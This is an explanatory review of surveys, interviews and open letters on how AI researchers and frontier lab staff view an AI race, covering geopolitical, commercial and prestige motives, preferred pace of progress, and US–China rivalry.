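# Surveys of AI researchers and lab staff on race perceptions and motivations

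## What these surveys ask, and of whom

Politicians, executives and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China, or between frontier labs. These labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since at least 2016, research groups have asked the people who do the technical work how fast AI should advance, whom they trust to control it, whether they would build it for the military, and why they work where they do. The evidence includes large questionnaires, small sets of interviews, open letters and occasional public resignations. Most of the large questionnaires date from 2019 to 2024 and reached mainly academics.

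### Why the views of AI workers matter

Few people can do this work, and a handful of firms employ many of them. RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* said that the most AI talent was in large software companies that earn most of their revenue outside defence, and reported concerns that the US Department of Defense (DOD) was badly placed to recruit from them. Frontier labs compete for the same people with ever-larger pay packages, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). An employer in that market cannot easily replace a team that quits.

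One reason to survey machine learning researchers, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), is that they can choose to work for organisations that match their values and can press their current employers to change. The paper cites Google, where some 3,000 employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer vision project, and the company then decided not to renew the contract. Fortune (2026) reported in September on a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with lives.

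Leaders make claims about what the industry wants or will accept. After the Maven protest, the press wrote of a rift between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos warned that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the DOD. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines whether the protesters were representative of their colleagues. Another claim is that a lab that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival, an objection that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces to the industry itself. Staff may share that reasoning or may only work for people who do, and the only way to find out is to ask them or watch what they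 do.

### Three motives for wanting to be first

People can want to be first on behalf of their country (the geopolitical motive), their company (the commercial motive), or themselves and their team (the prestige motive).

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The next day he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post with the words "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", a clear example of the geopolitical motive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the episode.

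In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a startup founder who described the commercial motive. The founder said that labs "need to and want to win against each other" and that holding back a finished model is expensive for a company that must show investors rising revenue. The founder was describing other people's motives from outside the labs.

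Prestige is harder to identify as a motive. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted by Transformer, describes the American pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) as a "heroic narrative" in which one lab crosses a threshold and opens a new era. A scientist who wants to be part of that moment has a prestige motive, regardless of any national or financial one. The questionnaires barely cover this motive. Aiken and colleagues included a related item, "low prestige work", as a possible reason to turn down a DOD project, but wanting to avoid such work is different from wanting to be first.

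One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whom a person would mind losing to. An OpenAI employee with a purely geopolitical motive would be content to see Anthropic win, since both companies are American, but one with a commercial motive would not. An employee who cares only about prestige would be sorry to see even another OpenAI team win.

In practice the motives are mixed, and executives' public statements are a poor guide to how much each one matters. Scale AI sold services to the DOD while Wang was warning about China. Transformer accepts that some people who tell the China story believe it sincerely, and that others want government contracts or lighter regulation. Two researchers who agree that "there is an AI race" could also be thinking of different races. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race to AGI, so far as one exists, is between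 companies headquartered mostly in the United States.

### Belief, approval, pressure and motivation

Discussions of how AI workers see the race often run four things together:

- belief: the person thinks that a race exists;
- approval: the person thinks the race is a good thing, or at least that their side is right to run it;
- pressure: the person feels a need to move faster, or take less care, because a rival might get there first;
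- motivation: the wish to win is part of why the person does the work.

A hypothetical engineer joined a frontier lab because the problems were interesting. She is sure the labs are racing. Her manager cut three weeks of testing from her schedule because a competitor had announced a launch. She thinks the race is reckless and would not much mind if the competitor won. She believes the race is real and feels pressure from it, but she does not approve of it and it does not motivate her.

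In July 2026, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. In an added comment, he wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race", that going slower would buy time, and that no single actor is willing to stop alone. He believes there is a race and clearly disapproves of it. He describes the pressure on "actors" in general, but does not say how it affects his own work or why he took the job.

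Other combinations are just as possible. A researcher may want the United States to lead but feel no pressure, because she thinks its lead is secure. A company can disapprove of a race in advance and then take part in it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes, for example, that OpenAI's Charter expresses concern that late-stage AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions.

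Questionnaires seldom include a direct question about any of the four, so readers have to infer them from related questions. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to "carefully manage" various issues over the next ten years, including the risk from US–China competition over AI. A low score could come from someone who sees no race, someone who sees one but thinks it harmless, or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, someone who thinks the risk is real but doubts that careful management by companies and governments would help.

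### Slowing alone and slowing together

Someone who disapproves of the race may still not want their employer to drop out of it. A slowdown can be unilateral, where one developer slows and the others carry on, or coordinated, where all developers slow together.

An engineer can consistently oppose one lab slowing down alone and favour labs slowing down together. If one of two equally advanced labs halves its pace, it will probably lose customers, and the other will still reach the dangerous systems at about the same time. If both halve their pace, neither loses ground to the other and both have more time for safety work.

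*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts the same reasoning into an economic model. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving sooner improves a lab's chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab stands to keep. A lab that slows alone therefore gives up some of its chance at the prize and remains exposed to accidents at all the others. In the model, labs would go too fast even without the prize, because part of the danger from a lab's research falls on its competitors and the lab does not count all of it.

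The wording of a question determines which kind of slowdown respondents are considering. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and added: "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." Respondents who chose "slower" were therefore expressing a preference about a coordinated slowdown. Their answers don't show what they would want if their employer had to slow down alone.

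*Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and each country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow unilaterally. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing everyone. They do not ask their own employers to slow down now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

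### Who answers

The largest studies recruit people who have written research papers. Zhang and colleagues invited people with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. They acknowledge that a conference sample may underweight industry researchers who work on products. Grace and colleagues widened the pool to six conferences and journals for the third round of a series that the research group AI Impacts runs. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used an online archive of preprints, which are papers that researchers post without waiting for peer review. They chose it partly because people in companies also post there, but 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Their sample also included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who only apply it.

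The second population is industry employees with AI or software skills, whether or not they publish. Aiken and colleagues used LinkedIn to find such employees in six American metropolitan areas, selecting them by skills, employer and location. Most respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, and engineering was the most common main activity. RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* covers software engineers and other technical staff at leading technology corporations and in the defence industry. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that the RAND survey also included alumni of university computer science programmes and ran between December 2020 and April 2021. The Aiken and RAND studies are both about military work, and neither singled out frontier labs.

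Claims about a race mostly concern frontier lab staff, the group that the studies reach least. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, of whom seven worked at a frontier lab and four had left one. They recruited through published papers, conference workshops, professional connections and recommendations from earlier interviewees. The July 2026 list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* is far larger, with 1,171 people, but they volunteered to endorse a text, and nobody recorded the views of colleagues who declined.

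These populations overlap only a little. A Google DeepMind scientist who publishes at NeurIPS could appear in all three, while an engineer who runs training at a frontier lab but publishes nothing and ignores open letters could easily appear in none. The author surveys overlap a good deal with one another. Zhang and colleagues re-invited some participants from the 2016 round of the AI Impacts series, and *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), on researchers' immigration preferences, uses the same 524 respondents as Zhang and colleagues. Agreement between two author surveys is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached different people.

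### Survey terms

- Sampling frame: the list of people from which a survey draws those it invites. No ready list of AI researchers existed, so O'Donovan and colleagues built one from the names of 165,226 authors.
- Response rate: the share of invited people who answer. Some studies count everyone who starts the questionnaire, others only those who finish.
- Nonresponse bias: the error that arises when those who answer differ in their views from those who do not. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague so that strong opinions about the subject would not decide who took part.
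- Framing effect: a change in answers that comes from how a question is worded or ordered. To check for one, Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely a milestone was by a given year, and the other half in which year it would reach a given likelihood.
- Embedded experiment: a part of a survey in which respondents randomly receive different versions of a scenario or question. Aiken and colleagues described a DOD contract to some people as a project to predict extreme weather and to others as one to equip soldiers with augmented reality headsets.
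- Stated preference: what people say they want or would do. Zhang and colleagues asked opponents of work on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up, with resignation among the options.
- Revealed preference: what people's choices suggest they want, given the options they had. Resigning in protest says a good deal about a person's wishes, while staying says less, because someone may stay for a visa or for want of a better post.

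CSET's survey experiment measured stated rather than revealed preferences, because the contracts in it were hypothetical. In a later comparison of the two military surveys, CSET nevertheless treats its own questions about willingness to work on a project as a measure of behaviour, and RAND's questions about comfort as a measure of attitude.

### The main studies

The last column shows which of belief, approval, pressure and motivation each survey's questions most closely match. None of the teams set out to measure these under those names.

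| Study | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 | Approval (of military work); belief, indirectly, through the item on US–China competition |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | AI-skilled employees of US companies | 160 | Approval and motivation, for DOD projects only |
| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | Engineers at technology firms and defence contractors; computer science alumni | 1,178 | Approval (of military uses) |
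| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 | Approval (of the pace, if all projects change speed together) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Preprint authors | 4,260 | None directly; an open question about worries |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | Researchers in labs, universities and elsewhere | 25, including 11 current or former frontier lab staff | Belief and pressure, in interviewees' own words |
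| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Frontier company employees who chose to sign | 1,171 signatories (a statement, not a survey) | Belief and pressure, at the level of companies and countries |

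## Large questionnaires of published researchers on the pace of AI and who controls it

The largest questionnaires of published AI researchers come from two groups. AI Impacts has run its survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in the summer of 2022, 2,778 in October 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Both groups asked about the pace of AI and who has power over it, though neither set out to study racing.

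The survey responses are much older than the papers that report them. Grace and colleagues published the 2022 and 2023 results in a journal in October 2025, and the UCL paper came out in March 2026. All respondents in both datasets answered before Scale AI's "AI War" advertisement of January 2025, and about two years or more before frontier lab staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that results from the 2024 wave of the AI Impacts series should be out soon. AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 wave and the UCL survey both had more respondents.

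### The preferred pace of progress

To the question of which rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic, Grace and colleagues' respondents answered as follows in October 2023.

| Rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Respondents split almost evenly between those who preferred faster progress (39%) and those who preferred slower progress (35%), and few wanted a large change in either direction. Either side could cite these figures, since 62% wanted AI to progress no faster than it was and 66% wanted it to progress no slower.

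Respondents were instructed to assume that all projects change speed equally, so no project would gain on its rivals. Someone who wanted speed only for fear of losing would then have no reason to pick "faster". If they followed the instruction, the 39% who picked it presumably had other reasons, such as wanting new medicines sooner. A wish for fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a geopolitical or commercial motive.

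The 35% share who favored slower progress is probably an upper limit on support for a unilateral slowdown. Someone who wants the whole field to keep its pace or speed up is unlikely to want their own lab to slow down, unless they distrust that lab in particular.

A researcher could feel more optimistic about a world with slower AI progress and still oppose a law to enforce it, perhaps because she trusts governments even less than she trusts the labs. The answers also don't show whether respondents believed a race was under way, since someone who saw no race could have chosen any of the five options.

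Even an equal slowdown can favor the leading lab. Suppose one lab is a year ahead of another and both drop to half speed. The second lab now needs two years to reach the first lab's current position, so the lead has doubled in calendar time. A respondent could therefore have preferred "slower" to protect the leader. Probably few people reasoned this way while filling in a questionnaire, but the instruction does not rule it out.

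"Current speed" meant the speed in October 2023, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT. In July 2026 the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote, in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, that "the pace of progress is itself accelerating". If she is right, the 27% who chose the current speed in 2023 were choosing a slower pace than the one that followed, and their answers are not evidence that they support the pace in 2026.

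The UCL team instead asked respondents how far they agreed that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, Tech Brew (2025) reported. The team did not tell respondents to assume that all projects would speed up or slow down together, so a researcher could agree because she thinks her country must not fall behind or because she wants better diagnostic tools in hospitals.

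The 29% is 13 points higher than the 16% who chose "much faster" in 2023, the option closest in strength to "as quickly as possible", but the gap may not be due to racing. The two teams surveyed different people, eight months apart, and one asked them to agree or disagree with a statement while the other asked them to choose along a scale. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The UCL result does show that in mid-2024 more published researchers opposed maximum speed than supported it, even when they were free to take rivals into account.

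O'Donovan and colleagues found that respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The team's full report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists a "sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings.

Race reasoning could explain this pattern, since people who believe somebody will build AGI anyway may see little point in holding back and want their own side to be first. Enthusiasm could also explain it, since people who are excited about AI may both expect AGI and want it soon. However, respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely than other respondents to name existential risk or alignment (making AI systems act on human values) as their greatest worry, at 5% against 1%, and less likely to name hype,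 at 2% against 10%. This complicates the enthusiasm explanation, because the group that was keener on speed also contained a larger share of people who mainly feared catastrophe. Those who wanted speed and those who feared catastrophe may be different individuals, though, and the team tested only whether the groups differed, not why.

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 35% from 2023, because Grace and colleagues offered no option to stop and asked about AI progress as a whole rather than frontier development alone. A researcher who wants better medical imaging software next year but opposes more powerful general-purpose models could answer "somewhat faster"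 in the 2023 survey and "stop" in the newer one. Still, the newer result makes it risky to quote the even split of 2023 as the field's current opinion.

### Expected dates and the value of being first

People have more reason to hurry if they think advanced AI is close. Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that this would be feasible by 2060. By October 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027.

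Grace and colleagues also asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of the time they had worked in it. In 2023, 60% said the second half and 17% said the first. Both results describe how fast researchers thought AI was moving, which can add to a sense of urgency, but they aren't evidence that anyone felt pressure from a rival.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Almost all the questions stayed the same between surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in wording are unlikely to explain the recurring difference.

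The finding that researchers with first degrees from Asia expect human-level AI sooner is the closest the AI Impacts series comes to comparing opinion across the Pacific. It does not show that they feel more pressure to build it, because a forecast is only a belief about dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in fifteen years may dread it, while someone who expects it in fifty may be working hard to bring it forward. The place of a first degree is also a weak sign of loyalty, since "Asia" covers India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and a graduate of a university in Beijing may have spent her whole career in California. At most, the result is background to the geopolitical motive, as it does not measure whether respondents want their country to win.

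Being first is a bigger advantage if the first very capable system quickly becomes far more capable. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the argument for such an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements speed up further improvements, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct.

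Their answers to more specific questions were more moderate. The median respondent in 2023 put the chance of a dramatic rise in the rate of technological progress at 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and at 80% within thirty years. For AI that is vastly better than humans in all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. Someone with these views would expect large changes to follow, but probably not within a couple of years, so reaching high-level machine intelligence six months after a competitor looks more like a commercial setback than a permanent defeat. However, the respondents were estimating the speed of global progress, and one lab could gain a large lead over the others without a global acceleration.

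Frontier lab staff described a more immediate prospect in July 2026, writing that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The difference may come from the date or from the population, and these two sources aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

### More safety research

Race pressure can lead developers to take less care, so researchers' views on safety are relevant. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present. They defined this as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. The share who wanted it to have a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, so nearly all the growth came before ChatGPT's release. The earlier figures come from small groups (167 people in 2016 and 263 in 2022), while 1,329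 people answered in 2023.

In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research and 35% wanted slower progress. Each question went to a random part of the sample. If the two groups held similar views, at least 35% of researchers wanted more safety research but did not prefer slower progress. They would make up at least half of those who wanted more safety research. Most of the people who wanted more safety research could get it without a slowdown, for example if a government funded safety institutes or a lab hired a second team.

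In 2023, 58% of respondents put at least a 5% chance on extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction, but only 35% preferred slower progress. By the same subtraction, at least about 23% saw that level of risk and did not prefer slower progress. This is not evidence of race pressure, because the question on pace excluded rivals from consideration. These respondents may have thought that the benefits were worth the risk, or that delay would not make AI any safer.

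Another result suggests that a general wish for safety may do little to change a researcher's own priorities. Grace and colleagues presented respondents with a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may carry out a request to the letter and miss what the person wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Researchers can agree that society should do more without giving anything up, whereas changing subject can mean giving up a good deal. The 70% figure is therefore evidence of approval, but it is weak evidence of what respondents would do if a competitor were about to publish or launch first.

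### Governments, companies and control

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these respondents, 73% said that rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71% said the same of AI worsening inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals. False information ranked highest, at 86%. More than 30% of respondents chose substantial or extreme concern for every scenario, so a high figure alone does little to set a scenario apart.

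The AI Impacts result on authoritarian rulers bears more directly on the geopolitical motive than any other in the series. Respondents could mark this scenario as a serious concern for different reasons. Some may accept the argument, often made by American advocates of racing, that the United States must lead because the alternative is an authoritarian China. Others may fear their own government, or think that *any* lab building powerful systems is arming the world's dictators and ought to stop. The scenario covers rulers and their own people, not war or competition between states. Grace and colleagues also note that respondents may find a scenario concerning because it would be terrible or because it is likely.

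None of the eleven scenarios described countries racing each other or companies cutting corners to beat a rival. Respondents could add a worry of their own, and 115 did. They could mention a race only there, and people rarely fill in an "other" box.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked more directly about companies, and in mid-2024 a majority of their respondents agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over the priorities of AI research. This is relevant to the commercial motive, but the respondents were judging other people's motives. Most of them worked outside companies, where industry's growing influence can mean fewer resources and less say. An academic who resents this could object to the companies' power or could simply wish that universities were ahead.

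Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, meaning roughly that anyone may download and adapt them. This is hard to reconcile with wanting one's own company or country to keep a lead, because rivals can use a published model the same day. However, the team did not define open source, and academics benefit from free access to models they cannot afford to train.

Researchers in industry and academia differed only a little over training data, which companies want in large quantities and at low cost. Among respondents in industry, 43% said that AI companies should train models on text and images only with the creator's explicit permission, against 47% of those in academic roles. Across the whole sample, only one in four would let companies use anything publicly available. This is some evidence against a strong commercial motive among the rank and file, since industry researchers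 who simply adopted their employers' commercial interests should differ sharply from academics. It may not apply to frontier labs in particular, because the industry category includes everyone in a firm who posted a paper, from a bank's data scientist to an engineer at a chip maker.

The UCL team asked how government funding for AI should change in various areas. Respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. People with a strong geopolitical motive would be expected to put defence near the top. However, respondents came from 92 countries, so they had different governments in mind, and someone who wants their country to lead in AI could want it to do so through healthcare and education.

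O'Donovan and colleagues cite a smaller survey that touches on the goal of the race. It asked 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to choose between designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and pursuing AGI directly; 77% chose the first and 23% the second. Several frontier labs say their aim is AGI, so most respondents preferred a different priority from theirs. The question was a little loaded, since few people would reject an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and lab staff would say they are pursuing both.

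### The one greatest worry

The UCL questionnaire also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand using 51 codes, assigning up to three to each answer. Each of the codes closest to racing applied to few answers.

| Code | Share of answers | What it covers | Motive it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | 3.9% | Control of AI by a few dominant actors | Mainly commercial |
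| Profit-driven | 3.2% | Commercial priorities placed above the public interest | Commercial |
| Tech companies | 2.1% | The control and behaviour of large technology firms | Commercial |
| Speed | 1.6% | Rapid development of ever larger models | None in particular |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% | AI progress stalling or pausing | None in particular |
| AI research ecosystem | 0.9% | The norms and direction of AI research | Prestige, loosely |
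| Geopolitics | 0.2% | International competition or conflict | Geopolitical |

Fewer than ten of the 3,718 respondents (0.2%) named geopolitics. One of them feared a new cold war with high tensions and many conflicts. The three codes about companies and concentrated power cover between 3.9% and 9.2% of answers, depending on how much the codes overlap. Even the lower figure is at least fifteen times the share for geopolitics. Respondents raised both subjects unprompted, so this comparison is fairer than most. In the summer of 2024, published researchers who volunteered a worry of this kind mentioned corporations far more often than rival states.

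Speed also ranks low, and worries about AI going too fast were only slightly more common than worries that it would stall. Some answers under "speed" have little to do with racing. The team's example is a respondent who was troubled by how quickly industry is putting AI into almost everything and found it hard to tell fact from fiction. An example under "AI research ecosystem" was that the leading edge of research is no longer in universities. This complaint about who gets to lead research is closer to the prestige motive than anything else in either survey.

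The coding also spread some relevant answers across other codes. One respondent worried about what "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would do with AI, which the team uses as its example of malicious use, the largest code at 10.6%. Another wrote that AGI was approaching and that "we are not ready in terms of safety", which the team uses as its example of a general safety code. Both respondents might well have agreed that there is a dangerous race if asked.

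Asking respondents only for their greatest worry leaves out their other concerns. The UCL survey also let respondents tick negative effects of AI on a list, and Tech Brew reported that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, while only 8.8% of written answers gave it as the greatest worry. The use of personal data without consent was a concern for 65% on the list, but privacy came up in just 4.0% of the written answers. A majority also thought that technology companies have too much influence over research, but 2.1% gave those companies as their greatest worry.

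Existential risk was the greatest worry in 3.4% of answers to the UCL survey. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answered the title question of her article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". In the 2023 AI Impacts wave, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and they can hardly have been indifferent to them. The two teams disagree about how to word such questions, but their figures are compatible, because a researcher can take a 5% risk of extinction seriously and still worry more about fake news this year.

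We can't reliably estimate from the 0.2% who wrote in geopolitics how many researchers would have ticked it on a list. The list figure was about nine times the written one for misinformation and about sixteen times for privacy, and the multiple could be far larger for a subject so rarely volunteered. The mix of countries may also have lowered the 0.2%, because researchers elsewhere may see rivalry between the United States and China as a matter for other people's employers. Of those who gave their country of work, a quarter were in the United States, 8% in China and 29% in the European Union. The questionnaire was available only in English.

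## What researchers in the United States and China say about rivalry between the two countries

The author surveys from 2019 to 2024 provide little evidence about rivalry between the United States and China. Almost nobody in the UCL survey named geopolitics as their greatest worry, and the 2023 AI Impacts survey did not include a scenario about rival states. Other sources are questionnaires about geopolitics, interviews with people in the two countries, and researchers' decisions about where to live.

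### Questionnaires that mention the two countries

The survey of AI researchers that deals most openly with geopolitics comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), as part of a panel report on the future of AI research. This is the survey of 475 people that O'Donovan and colleagues cite on the pursuit of AGI. The last of the report's 17 chapters covers the geopolitics of AI. Smith (2025) explains in *Report on the future of AI research* that every chapter has a part on "community opinion".

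Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. By region, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. The figure for Asia includes China, which is not reported separately.

Respondents chose which themes to answer questions about. About 260 people (slightly over 55%) answered the questions on reasoning, and about 150 (31%) answered those on robots and other embodied AI. Percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety, such as 49.38% and 71.88%, match 79 and 115 people out of 160. A percentage from the geopolitics chapter therefore likely describes a few hundred people at most, not all 475 respondents. Those who chose the geopolitics theme probably think about the subject more than those who skipped it, so their answers may exaggerate how much it matters to researchers in general. It is harder to guess whether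 they are more or less keen for their own country to win.

Francesca Rossi, then the AAAI's president, wrote in the introduction that companies and countries "compete fiercely and globally to lead the AI race". Rossi warned that the rivalry may restrict access to research results and infrastructure, and called for international cooperation. Rossi clearly believed that there was a race, but expressed no approval of it. None of the researchers Rossi chose for the panel gave an affiliation in China, so the panel lacked a view from China.

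Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe another survey of experts, run every month, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its 339 panellists include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier labs. The first three rounds, from June 2025, covered general AI progress, scientific discovery and the adoption of AI. The fourth, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and development, hiring, company valuations and data centres. The highlights published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* include nothing on the two countries. The ninth round covered catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic backsliding and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

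The panel collects forecasts, which are weak evidence of motives. Two panellists could both give Chinese companies a 40% chance of leading by 2030, even if one dreaded that outcome and the other didn't care. The experts' written explanations, which total over 460,000 words for the first three rounds, may be more useful. Searching them for mentions of China would show how often experts brought up the rivalry without being asked about it.

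Foreign policy researchers have been asked more pointed questions. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, by Brandt and Segal, reports on a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, about who will have the most advanced AI by 2035 and who will govern it. In the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asks which actor or coalition would be "most likely to have driven" a binding international framework, and one possible answer is an agreement between the United States and China. The respondents do not build AI, so their answers don't show what motivates the people who do.

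| Source | Respondents | Closest question | What the answers can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Machine learning authors | How important it is to manage the risk from US–China competition | Concern about the rivalry, mixed with faith in managing it |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | Concern about rulers who use AI to control their populations | Fear of authoritarian use by any state |
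| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Preprint authors | The one greatest worry, in their own words | Whether the rivalry comes to mind first |
| AAAI, report of March 2025 | Volunteers from the AI research community | A set of questions on geopolitics | Opinions of those who chose the theme |
| Murphy and colleagues, from June 2025 | Experts in AI, economics and policy | Forecasts of AI's progress, adoption and effects | Expectations |
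| CFR | Foreign-policy experts | Who would drive a binding framework by 2035 | Expectations of people outside AI research |

The large author surveys did not ask researchers whether they want their country to lead or whether that wish affects their work, so they cannot show whether researchers have a geopolitical motive. The surveys support neither the claim that American AI researchers are working to beat China nor the claim that researchers don't care which country wins.

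A survey team could easily write a better question, such as whether American lab employees would mind losing to a Chinese company more than to another American one. But some who said yes might be worried about the Chinese company's safety practices rather than its nationality.

### How people around American labs talk about China

In the absence of such a survey, journalists' conversations give some idea of how people in the American industry reason. In September, Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, described an argument that often comes up when people talk about AI safety:

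1. America must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. America therefore can't slow down.

People can make this argument without wanting America to win, because it starts from a fear of losing control of AI, which an engineer with no national feeling could share. The argument describes race pressure between countries, and a lab employee who makes it reveals something about their beliefs but little about their motives.

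The third step is a factual claim about China, and Thompson doubts that many of the people who rely on it know whether it is true. Many "blazingly intelligent" people in the industry told Thompson they were not China experts and then defended America's AI strategy by citing what China would do. The frontier lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* accept something close to the second step but treat the third as an open question, since they ask for an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible.

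On a WIRED podcast in the summer of 2026, the journalist Zoë Schiffer described China as a "boogeyman" in the United States that was "galvanizing people to work harder and faster". This is one reporter's impression, but Schiffer talks to many frontier companies. Those companies had also persuaded Schiffer that Chinese developers had copied American models through distillation, which is training a model on another's output. Will Knight, a colleague Schiffer was interviewing, replied that American companies do this to one another too. Schiffer suggested that they complain about China because complaining about an American rival would invite the reply that they had themselves taken books without permission. A company can thus present a commercial grievance as a national one, which also makes its staff's public remarks about China hard to interpret.

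Some of the argument came from official advice that industry figures helped write. Transformer points to the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In 2021 the commission warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The commission strongly influenced policy, but it represented the views of its members rather than those of programmers at technology companies.

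### What researchers in China say

The international surveys reached few people in China. Only 21 of the 524 respondents to the 2019 survey lived there. The UCL team's 2024 survey reached more, but it did not ask about the United States. Reporting is therefore more important as evidence about researchers in China than it would be if they were easier to survey.

Knight attended a conference in Beijing in the summer of 2026 and visited laboratories and companies. Knight's impression was that people there felt in competition with the United States and under a lot of pressure from the Trump administration, but saw the rivalry as "less of a zero-sum game" than Americans do. In their view, a company in either country could succeed without beating the other country.

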